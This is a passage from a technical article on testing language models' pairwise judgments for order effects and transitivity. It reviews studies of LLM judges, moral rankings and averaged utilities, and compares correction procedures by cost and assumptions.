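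This rules out pooling as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the order effect, which is still present in every answer within a fixed order. In the earlier example of wounding, betrayal and desecration, with an order effect of 1, the evaluator who showed C–B, B–A and C–A recorded 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55. Those choices contain no cycle, but they violate strong transitivity, which requires the last probability to be at least 0.65. The violation appears even though the model's preferences fit one scale and the order effect is constant, so strong transitivity is best tested on the log-odds mean.

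### Cycles in judgments of chatbot answers

Xu and colleagues measured how much the treatment of order changes the results for real judgments. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with answers from many chatbots, and two older models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three chatbots in pairs, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. They treated averages from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties and counted all 14 patterns as intransitive, then repeated the count without the tie band.

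The table gives the share of instructions with an intransitive result for four sets of three chatbots. The first column describes the quality gap between the first and second chatbots, then between the second and third.

| Quality gaps | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
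| Large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo appears 2.5 to 6 times as intransitive as GPT-4-Turbo. Without the band, each judge is less intransitive than the other in two of the four sets. Most of the reported intransitivity therefore comes from patterns with ties rather than cycles.

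The ties arise because GPT-3.5-Turbo chose mainly by position. In any one order its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so averaging the two orders often gave almost exactly one half. Suppose nine in ten averages fall inside the tie band, independently of one another, and the rest are equally likely to fall on either side. About 26% of triples will be intransitive, nearly all because they contain two ties and one narrow win. That is close to the 25% expected from a judge that always picks the first option and sees each pair once, in random order.

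Averaging both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair once in random order. The reduction was smallest when all three chatbots were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, had slightly fewer cases with random order, because averaging replaced arbitrary wins with ties, which the counting rule penalized about as often as the wins.

Removing the tie band also causes a problem, because even the smallest lean then counts as a preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that once position bias had cancelled out, other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, decided GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-ties. Such a bias produces a ranking, so a judge can have a low cycle rate while hardly comparing the quality of the answers. The soft deviation score did not depend on the tie band and clearly separated the judges, at 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.26 to 0.27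 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases were more frequent where swapping the order changed its preferences more, but a few occurred where no verdict flipped. For the three similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and only one of these was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues take the cases without flips as evidence that judges also have cyclic criteria of their own. One case in 217 is weak evidence for that, although instructions without flips are probably also the ones with the clearest differences in quality, where cycles are least likely.

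They then varied the prompt for the same three chatbots.

| Prompt | Instructions without flips | Intransitive, tie band | Intransitive, no band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct answer with a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |

Reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo flip less often but doubled its intransitive cases under either rule, so a judge with a low flip rate still needs to be tested for transitivity. The increase in intransitive cases may occur because a judge gives probabilities near 0 or 1 after arguing for a verdict. If the verdict still flips, the average is close to one half, where it counts as a tie or falls on an arbitrary side.

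The apparent effect of letting the judge declare ties depends on the counting rule. Among prompts with reasoning, allowing ties slightly reduced the number of intransitive cases when the tie band was applied but almost doubled it when the band was not, probably because a declared tie stays at one half under both rules. An evaluator who offers "equally wrong" as an answer should therefore count cycles separately from violations that involve ties.

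The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots by their win rates averaged over instructions. With one call per comparison in random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The average ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge was transitive on any particular question. The same caution applies to moral preferences averaged over many vignettes.

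### Testing transitivity after pooling both orders

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* found far fewer violations, but it pooled the answers from both orders before testing. Ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models chose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. The experiment used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the amounts and chances, and ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. Pooling the orders gave each test 20 answers per pair.

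The researchers tested weak transitivity and the mixture model with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the answers if the condition holds, divided by their probability if the choice probabilities can take any values. They counted a factor below 0.316 as a violation and one above 3.16 as support. Only 11 of 600 tests showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak transitivity. All 11 came from models tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The format of the question also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred in prompts with dollar signs on the amounts and chances as percentages.

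However, support for the mixture model is weak evidence of stable preferences. For example, a language model that always picks the first option has ten answers for each gamble in every pair after pooling, so all its estimated choice probabilities are one half. For five options, about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit the mixture model, which limits the Bayes factor in its favour to about 20. If every set is equally likely beforehand, the always-first model's Bayes factor comes close to that limit. Its Bayes factor for weak transitivity is about 1, which is inconclusive, because probabilities near one half could fall on either side of it.

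The mixture model was the best supported in most of the tests, most consistently for models without chat tuning. These models could be sampling from several rankings, but indifference or a strong order effect would produce the same result. Reporting the 20 answers separately for each order, with ten in each, would distinguish a strong order effect from the other two explanations.

### When flips count as violations

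*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the verdicts from both orders separate instead of averaging them. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may declare ties, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, including changes between a win and a tie. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ranking that allows ties.

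The second measure consists largely of flips, although it sounds like a test for cycles. A ranking gives the same result for a pair in both orders, so every flip needs at least one change. The score for a question is therefore at least 15 times its instability. The table uses the published averages to separate that minimum from the rest of the score. The easy set compares answers from six different models, while the hard set compares six answers from the same model.

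| Judge and set | Total order violation | Minimum due to flips | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Chat, hard | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| Human annotators, hard | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

For the models in the table, flips account for at least 92% of the score. On the hard set, GPT-5 Chat is much less coherent than Gemini 2.5 Pro by total score, but its remainder after subtracting flips is smaller. The remainder is not a pure count of cycles either, because reversing a verdict that was the same in both orders takes two changes, and some flips also need two.

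Another cause of the human result is that different annotators judged the two orders of a pair. Pooling their answers can create cycles even if each annotator has a consistent ranking, as Si's example of three equal groups illustrates. The human sample was also small, with 20 graduate students judging a sample of 50 questions.

Feng and colleagues also tried to make verdicts more stable by having the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for all 15 pairs. This reduced instability by 16.1% and total order violation by 11.0%. Flips make up most of total order violation, so the result is better evidence for fewer flips than for fewer cycles. The same applies to their finding that more reasoning generally improved both scores, so it does not contradict the rise in intransitive cases that Xu and colleagues observed.

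If a judge always picks the option shown first, its choices look like a perfect ranking when every pair follows the order of one fixed list. SAGE shows each pair in both orders, so the same judge flips on every pair, and 15 of its 30 verdicts would have to change to be consistent with a ranking.

### What to report

A study of cycles should report the results for each order separately, the result for the average, and the number of triads (sets of three options) it could test in each case. It should describe the layout used for the first two, because "each order" usually means one list of the options and its reverse. It should also compare the rankings from the two orders, since both can be free of cycles and still contradict each other, as they do for a judge that always picks the first option.

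The study should state which average it uses and how it handles ties. If it uses a tie band, it should also count cycles without the band, and report true cycles separately from patterns that include ties. For the mixture model and strong transitivity, it should give results for both the arithmetic mean and the log-odds mean, because the results can differ even when both means give the same winners.

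The most informative figure is the number of cycles in which none of the three verdicts flips when the order is swapped. Such a cycle appears in both orders, remains under either average and passes a swap-consistency filter. Suppose a model compares seven wrongs, with all 35 triads testable, and produces four cycles in one order, six in the other and one in the average. If no verdict in the average's cycle flips, a symmetric order effect cannot explain it. If one of its verdicts flips, the cycle depends on how the two orders are weighed against each other, and the evaluator should repeat that pair with other wordings before calling the preferences cyclic.

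## What remains of moral rankings once order is controlled

Two studies from late 2026 tested language models on moral choices, showing every pair of options in both orders. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order within each pair changed most models' rankings. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does. Both groups disagree with *Utility Engineering* about what an average over orders represents.

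### Seven principles, six blocks, two orders

Wasson and colleagues took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people treat as moral issues: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each wrong is a sentence describing a violation of one principle, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness) or a man forbidding his wife to wear clothes he has not approved (liberty). They used human ratings to sort the sentences into six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one sentence per principle.

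Each block has 21 pairs, so six blocks in two orders make 252 prompts per model. Each model's responses to one block in one order give a set of 21 first-token choice probabilities, for a total of 60 sets across five models. Every set was tested for weak stochastic transitivity, for a stricter version in which the model must follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and for the mixture model of transitive orders. The last column counts the blocks in which both orders gave the same ranking or the same violations.

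| Model | Weak transitivity | 0.9 threshold | Mixture model | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

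Of the 24 sets that failed weak transitivity, 15 contain just one cyclic triple out of 35, the minimum needed to fail. Over all 60 sets, the appendix lists 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or 1.9%. Coin flips would give 25%, so the choices are far from random. But a model that mostly follows position can also produce few cycles, which makes the comparison between the two orders more important than the cycle count.

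### How far the rankings move

Reversing the order changed the ranking or its transitivity violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. This count treats a swap of two neighbours in the ranking the same as a complete reversal. The published rankings make it possible to count the flipped verdicts in the 14 combinations where both orders produced a ranking. When a set of verdicts satisfies weak transitivity, its ranking reproduces all 21 of them, so the number of flips is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently.

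| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Flips among the 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

The models fall into two distinct groups. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek keep most of their ranking when the order changes. In the five blocks from the other three models, order decided almost every verdict, and a strong preference for one slot can produce rankings like those seen in each single order. For instance, physical care never came last in the original order but came last in four of the reversed rankings.

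Wasson and colleagues did not test the average of the two orders within a block, but for GPT-5.2 the published rankings show that this average would still give a ranking in five of the six blocks. With two orders, the arithmetic and log-odds means always pick the same winner, so only the flipped pairs are in doubt. In these five blocks, every flipped pair consists of neighbours in the ranking and no principle belongs to two flipped pairs, so the result is a ranking whichever way the average decides them. The same is true of three of DeepSeek's four blocks. The exception is its first block, where sanctity flips against both authority and loyalty, and one of the four ways to decide those two pairs would create a cycle. For Gemini, Grok and Llama, the result depends on the sizes of the probabilities, which Wasson and colleagues have released.

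GPT-5.2's remaining block may contain a real cycle. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both violated transitivity on the same triple, in both orders. The three wrongs in the triple are a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech (authority), a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog (emotional care), and a former general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product (loyalty). If the cycle runs the same way in both orders, none of the verdicts flips, so a symmetric order effect cannot explain it. If it reverses, all three verdicts flip. The appendix does not give the direction, but the same direction is more likely because both models rarely flip elsewhere. The cycle rests on only three sentences, so the next test would be to reword them while keeping the acts the same.

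### An average over more than order

To imitate common practice, Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair's 12 probabilities, from six blocks and two orders. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture model, including Gemini, which had not satisfied the mixture model in any single set. All four ranked physical care as the worst violation and loyalty as the mildest. Wasson and colleagues call this result an aggregation artifact and conclude that averaging created the structure.

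This average cannot isolate the effect of averaging over orders, because it also pools six different sentences for each principle. For GPT-5.2, the sentences matter more than the order. Liberty tops its ranking in the first block, sanctity in the third and physical care in the fourth. Five pairs change between the first and third blocks in the original order, while reversing the order never changes more than two pairs. Separating the two influences would require averaging over the two orders within each block and, separately, over the six blocks within each order.

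The abstract's claim that the averaged structure matched none of the individual sets is also too strong. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, and DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from one of their own sets by one swap of adjacent items. Averaging also did not always create structure. Llama's average contains 11 cyclic triples, while none of its single sets has more than five and coin flips would produce 8.75 on average. Its averages probably lie so close to one half that tiny differences decide the winners.

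The models' rankings may agree because the models judge the severity of these particular acts much as human raters do, rather than because of moral principles. Within a block, the human ratings differ by as much as 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and raters judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. Five of the six physical-care sentences describe cruelty to animals. Averaged over the six blocks, the ratings give this order from most to least severe: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini match this order on 18 of 21 pairs, DeepSeek's on 17 and Grok's on 16.

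Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity may influence the rankings of principles. This influence does not undermine the transitivity tests, because larger differences in severity should make a ranking easier to maintain. A more serious limitation is that all five models answered without reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

### Fifty characters and several rankings

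Chawla and colleagues used characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Each of their 50 items combines a type of person, such as an executive or a pregnant woman, with the state of the crossing signal. Seven open models chose which person to sacrifice in each of the 1,225 pairs, shown in both orders. Two of the four prompts gave the model a role to play.

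The researchers first tested whether one scale could explain the choices:

1. Compute each character's average win rate against all the others.
2. Fit a curve that converts the gap between two win rates into a choice probability. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from that curve.
4. Compare the real violations of strong transitivity with the simulated ones.

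The real violations were larger for nearly every model and task. When the researchers repeated the test within each combination of prompt and order, the median excess in the average shortfall on the moral task ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B. The excess was positive in all eight combinations for every model. GPT-OSS also produced cycles. In one, it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

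A constant order effect could explain violations of strong transitivity within a single order, but not those in the pooled answers, because with balanced orders the arithmetic mean still rises steadily with the score gap. But the pooled answers mix four prompts, and such a mixture can also violate strong transitivity. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders within each prompt would rule out both explanations.

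The test covers single-scale models in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, which is how Chawla and colleagues define a random utility model. A single scale with unequal noise can still produce the violations. Suppose three options have independent, normally distributed scores. A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 7. A then beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 56% of the time, but A beats C only 61% of the time. This violates strong transitivity even though a single ranking underlies the choices. Chawla and colleagues count the model in *Utility Engineering* among those they test, but that model gives each option its own variance, so the test does not refute it. Outright cycles would refute it, because with independent normal scores the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

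Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by a mixture of rankings. For each answer, the model draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry scores θ that belong to that ranking:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

They allowed up to five rankings and tested the fit on pairs they left out. In most cases, the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on the moral task and on a task about atomic half-lives. The table gives the effective number of rankings on the moral task, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight.

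| Source of the choices | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 |
| Human participants | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (unreliable fit) | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 |

Some of these rankings are easy to interpret. The human ranking with the most weight (59%) favors protecting children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4's only ranking is similar. Another human ranking, with 26% of the weight, favors protecting doctors and executives. The number of rankings for DeepSeek-R1 is less certain because it is close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four or fewer.

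Plural values cannot be the whole explanation, however. Gemma 4 needs only one ranking, yet it has more excess violations (0.033) than GPT-OSS (0.026), which needs almost four. Factual questions also produced several rankings. When DeepSeek-R1 ranked 50 US cities by population, Denver came third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the largest component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it could also explain some of the moral components.

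The data also cannot show which answers came from the same ranking, because the fit uses only the number of wins for each pair. Any process with the same 1,225 win rates would fit equally well. Asking about several related pairs in one conversation would be more informative, because a model using a single ranking throughout should give answers consistent with it. Context may also determine which ranking a model uses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared five models in five deployment contexts and found that context shifted their preferences far more than option order or paraphrasing did.

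### What the average over orders represents

*Utility Engineering* makes the strongest case for treating the average as a preference. Its researchers asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, drawing on 500 outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually sampled ten answers per prompt, pooled the counts from both orders, and gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

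P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has the same role as the logistic function in Bradley–Terry. An algorithm then chose more pairs whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had few comparisons. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles. That is far below chance and not very different from the 1.9% in the sets of Wasson and colleagues. They fail a whole set if it contains even one cycle.

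The argument for averaging is that order is irrelevant to the question, so removing its influence should reveal the underlying preference. The paper also supports its reading of "always pick A" as indifference with an example. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. On this reading, the car is worth about $3,000 to GPT-4o.

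A model with a mild preference and a constant order effect would give the same answers, because the order effect would decide only the close comparison. Varying the sum in small steps and reading the token probabilities would distinguish this from indifference. If GPT-4o is indifferent over a range of sums, its mean log-odds will stay at zero across that range. If the order effect is overriding a mild preference, the mean log-odds will rise with the sum even while the answer remains "A".

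*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* provides evidence against reading these answers as indifference. Nine models answered 18 value dilemmas 40 times each, with the labels swapped in half of the trials. Through a client that left little room for reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter under both labellings in all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so in 22% of them. Its average decisiveness, which is 0 for even splits and 1 for unanimous choices, rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the same letter under both labellings in 61% of dilemmas through the subscription client, 39% when the researchers bypassed that client, and 22% with reasoning. Reasoning may have created some of these preferences, and the paper does not treat the later answers as the models' true values. But an even split in the first condition did not predict an even split in the next.

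Allowing a neutral answer tests indifference more directly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" as answers to moral dilemmas, excludes them from the ranking and reports their frequency separately. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that forced choice may itself have produced the preferences over human lives reported in *Utility Engineering*. In its own experiment, models ranked countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

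Wasson and colleagues object to averaging before testing. Their best argument is that averaging can make choices fit the mixture model but can never make a good fit worse enough to fail, so a good fit afterwards is weak evidence. In use, the model also judges wrongs in one wording and one order at a time, and the averaged ranking may describe none of its actual decisions. But verdicts from a single order include the full order effect, so they aren't a neutral record of preference either. Grok's first block, where 20 of 21 verdicts flipped, is a good test of whether averaging recovers an underlying ranking. If the difference in log-odds between the orders is about the same for every pair, and the mean log-odds form a ranking that also predicts answers to reworded vignettes, Grok probably has a ranking underneath a large order effect. If the differences are erratic and the ranking doesn't predict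 those answers, averaging has only made the answers look orderly.

Chawla and colleagues accept balancing the orders but object to then fitting a single ranking, as is usually done. Their strongest evidence is that a mixture of rankings better predicts pairs left out of the fit. A user who receives one sampled answer may receive it from any of those rankings. The main objection is that confusion, order effects that differ between pairs, and differences between prompts could also improve the mixture's fit. Their case would be much stronger if the same rankings reappeared within each prompt after correction for order, and if a model's answers within one conversation followed only one of them.

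These positions are largely compatible because they concern different averages. Averaging over orders is justified for a single pair whose order effect is symmetric. An average over vignettes describes a principle and depends on which vignettes the evaluator chose. An average over repeated answers gives the model's overall tendency, whether or not several rankings produce it.

### Averaged rankings in recent studies

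Zhou and Ackerman (2026) still follow the procedure of *Utility Engineering* in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between saving different numbers of people or animals, and between political policies. They showed each sampled pair in both orders at temperature 0 and counted an invalid answer as half a vote for each option. If a model's choice flips when the order is reversed, each option gets one vote, so position bias has the same effect on the fit as indifference or unusable answers.

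The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices on pairs left out of the fit. Many of those pairs were probably easy, since saving 1,000 people is plainly better than saving one. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for the policies, which had no such numbers to compare. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Texts written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time. The averaged ranking predicted further choices of the same kind, but it did not reveal a motive that affected the models' work.

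In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether averaged preferences extend to new options. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Models compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. If a model's preferences are coherent, an outcome's win rate should never fall as the outcome improves. The table gives the share of comparisons that passed.

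| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Order may account for some of these failures. At temperature 0, ten repetitions in one order are nearly identical, so most averages across both orders should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verdict on just one version flips when the order is reversed, a sequence of 1, 1, 1 can become 1, 0.5, 1, which fails the test. The researchers could check this by testing each order separately and counting the failures in which no verdict flips.

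## Choosing a procedure by cost, access and checks

Showing a pair in both orders takes one extra call and removes any order effect that helps both options equally. Corrections that use fewer calls need a stronger assumption, usually that the order effect b is the same for every pair. The table compares the procedures for pairwise judgments.

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Token probabilities needed? | Bias it removes if its assumption holds | Sign that the assumption has failed |
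|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call in random order | 1 | No | Position bias in totals over many pairs, but not in single verdicts | An option's win rate depends on how often it happened to come first |
| Averaging both orders | 2 | Only for the log-odds mean | Any order effect that helps both options of a pair equally | The averaged ranking does not predict answers to reworded pairs |
| Swap-consistency filter | 2 | No | The same | Confident but opposite answers in the two orders, which the tie rule would treat as indifference |
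| Contextual calibration | 1, plus about 3 per prompt template | Yes | An order effect that is the same for placeholders and all real pairs | A few real pairs shown in both orders give a different b |
| Batch calibration | 1 | Yes | A constant order effect, if the score gaps average zero | Reversing every pair in the batch changes the constant |
| PriDe | 1.05, with 5% of pairs in both orders | Yes | A constant order effect | b differs between the sampled pairs |
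| Fitting b with the scores | 1 in a varied layout, 2 to check the fit | No, but they help | A constant order effect | A separate b or preference for each pair predicts new answers clearly better |
| Adaptive repetition | About 3 to 9 | No | The same as averaging both orders | Answers vary between repeats in both orders |

Repeated answers can replace token probabilities, but they require many more calls to the model. None of these procedures removes the influence of a vivid description, because the description moves with its option when the order changes.

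### Call budgets

Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of seven wrongs, which contain 126 pairs and require 252 calls per model to cover both orders. The 50 items of Chawla and colleagues form 1,225 pairs. Covering two orders and four wordings takes 9,800 calls for each model and task, before any repeats.

| Design | One order | One order and placeholders | One order and PriDe on 5% | Both orders | Both orders, ten repeats |
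|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven wrongs in six blocks | 126 | 129 | 133 | 252 | 2,520 |
| Fifty items in four wordings | 4,900 | 4,912 | 5,145 | 9,800 | 98,000 |

In the smaller design, a single-order correction saves about 120 calls with one-token answers, which is too little to justify the extra assumption. In the larger design, it saves more than 4,600 calls, or more than 46,000 if the evaluator repeats every prompt ten times.

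Questions with four options allow larger reductions in the number of calls. For 1,000 questions, showing every order takes 24,000 calls, showing only the four rotations takes 4,000, and showing one order and its reverse takes 2,000. PriDe takes 1,150 calls when it rotates the options in 5% of the questions.

Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, can't be used to test whether a model's preferences contain cycles. It can rank 50 items with at most 237 comparisons, instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair, but it skips the other comparisons by assuming that the choices are transitive. It would therefore return a ranking even if the preferences ran in cycles.

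The number of calls is also a poor guide to compute when models reason before answering. In the experiments by Chawla and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 14B used 44.4 GPU-hours over four tasks, while Qwen 2.5 14B, which is the same size but does not reason first, used 0.9. The final runs for all seven models took about 251 GPU-hours, but preliminary runs, failures and debugging brought the total to about 1,155. A budget that covers only the planned calls is likely to be too small.

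### A pilot before a single-order correction

A pilot shows a small sample of pairs in both orders and computes b for each one. If the evaluator then shows the remaining pairs once and subtracts the pilot's average, b̄, the corrected log-odds of choosing the first option are:

s + (b − b̄)

Here s is the preference for the first option, b is that pair's own order effect, and b̄ is the average order effect. The corrected verdict is wrong when b − b̄ has the opposite sign to s and is larger in size, so the variation in b matters more than its average. Suppose b is normally distributed across pairs and s is 0.4, as for the close pairs in the example of wounding, betrayal and desecration. The correction then picks the wrong option about 2% of the time if the standard deviation of b is 0.2, and about 31% of the time if it is 0.8.

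A model's average position bias can hide how much the bias varies between pairs. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, asked three unnamed models to compare pairs of texts 12 times in each order. On one set of chatbot answers, the first model named the same winner in all 24 replies for 37% of pairs, favoured the first slot in 30% and favoured the second slot in 33%. Its average bias was close to zero, so subtracting the average would have changed almost nothing. On a set of programming answers, the third model favoured the first slot in 65% of pairs and the second in 4%, so subtracting a single constant could partly correct its bias.

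The pilot has to include close pairs, since order decides those most often, and the evaluator has to repeat it for each model. On the same summaries, Zhang and colleagues found an order effect about 20 times as large in one model as in another. Feng and colleagues had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers from their SAGE benchmark. Reversing the order gave inconsistent verdicts for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Flip rates like these are reason enough to use both orders, but the evaluator needs b for each pair to tell whether one constant would have been adequate.

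### Stopping early on easy pairs

Vardasbi and colleagues also tested a way to spend repeats only where they are needed:

1. Ask about the pair once in each order.
2. If one option has more votes, stop and record it as the winner.
3. If the vote is tied, ask once more in each order and count all the votes again.
4. Stop after 12 rounds, or 24 calls, and record a tie if neither option leads.

The rule relies on the model giving the same answer every time in at least one of the two orders. This held over 12 repetitions for all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that it happens when the option the model prefers is in the position it prefers. If the answers in the other order vary even once, the preferred option takes the lead and will probably keep it.

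The rule averaged 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair, 81% fewer than always making 24, and matched the accuracy of the 24-call majority. Stopping after one round was clearly less accurate. A second version uses the model's stated confidence to predict which ties will never break and stops earlier on those. It saved 87% of the calls but was slightly less accurate.

These savings may not carry over to a test for cycles. When the two orders in a round produce different winners, each option gains one vote and the vote stays tied, so the first round in which the orders agree decides the pair. Adaptive repetition therefore amounts to repeating a swap-consistency filter until it returns a verdict, and the log-odds of that verdict are again 2s.

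For wounding and betrayal, with a preference of 0.4 and an order effect of 1, the rule takes about five calls on average at temperature 1. It wrongly picks betrayal 31% of the time, compared with about 13% for the majority of 24 calls. At temperature 0.1, which Vardasbi and colleagues used, the rule would use all 24 calls on the same pair and still end in a tie 97% of the time. Two calls with token probabilities would reveal the preference.

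Evaluators can make the rule safer by requiring a larger lead. If they continue until one option has won three more agreeing rounds than the other, wounding wins 92% of the time, after an average of 32 calls. A pair with a preference of 3 and the same order effect needs about seven calls. Close pairs therefore get more calls, and evaluators don't have to identify them in advance.

Vote shares collected with early stopping are not estimates of choice probabilities. A pair that stops after one round has a 2–0 vote, even if its averaged probability is 0.58. To test strong stochastic transitivity or the mixture model, evaluators need either a fixed number of replies per pair or a fit that accounts for the stopping rule.

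### When token probabilities are hidden

Even a model that provides token probabilities may provide them for only the most likely tokens. Wasson and colleagues received the top five from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, eight from Grok and 20 from Gemini, and ran Llama 4 on their own hardware to read its probabilities directly. If an answer such as "2" is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. The evaluator should record this upper limit instead of zero, because a probability of zero would make the log-odds infinite.

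If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator has to estimate them by sampling replies. With n independent replies to one prompt, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives the 95% margin of error when the true probability is near one half, and the standard error of s and b for a single pair.

| Replies in each order | Margin for one order | Margin for the mean of both orders | Standard error of s and of b |
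|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 22 points | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10 points | 7 points | 0.14 |

Ten replies per order are too few for close pairs. For wounding and betrayal, the pooled 20 replies favour the wrong option 15% of the time and split evenly another 15%. With 100 replies per order, the two outcomes together occur less than 1% of the time.

Sampling noise also makes b appear to vary between pairs. With ten replies per order, a pilot's estimates of b would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 even if the true b were the same for every pair. The evaluator should subtract the variance expected from sampling from the observed variance before concluding that b varies.

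### How reasoning changes order sensitivity

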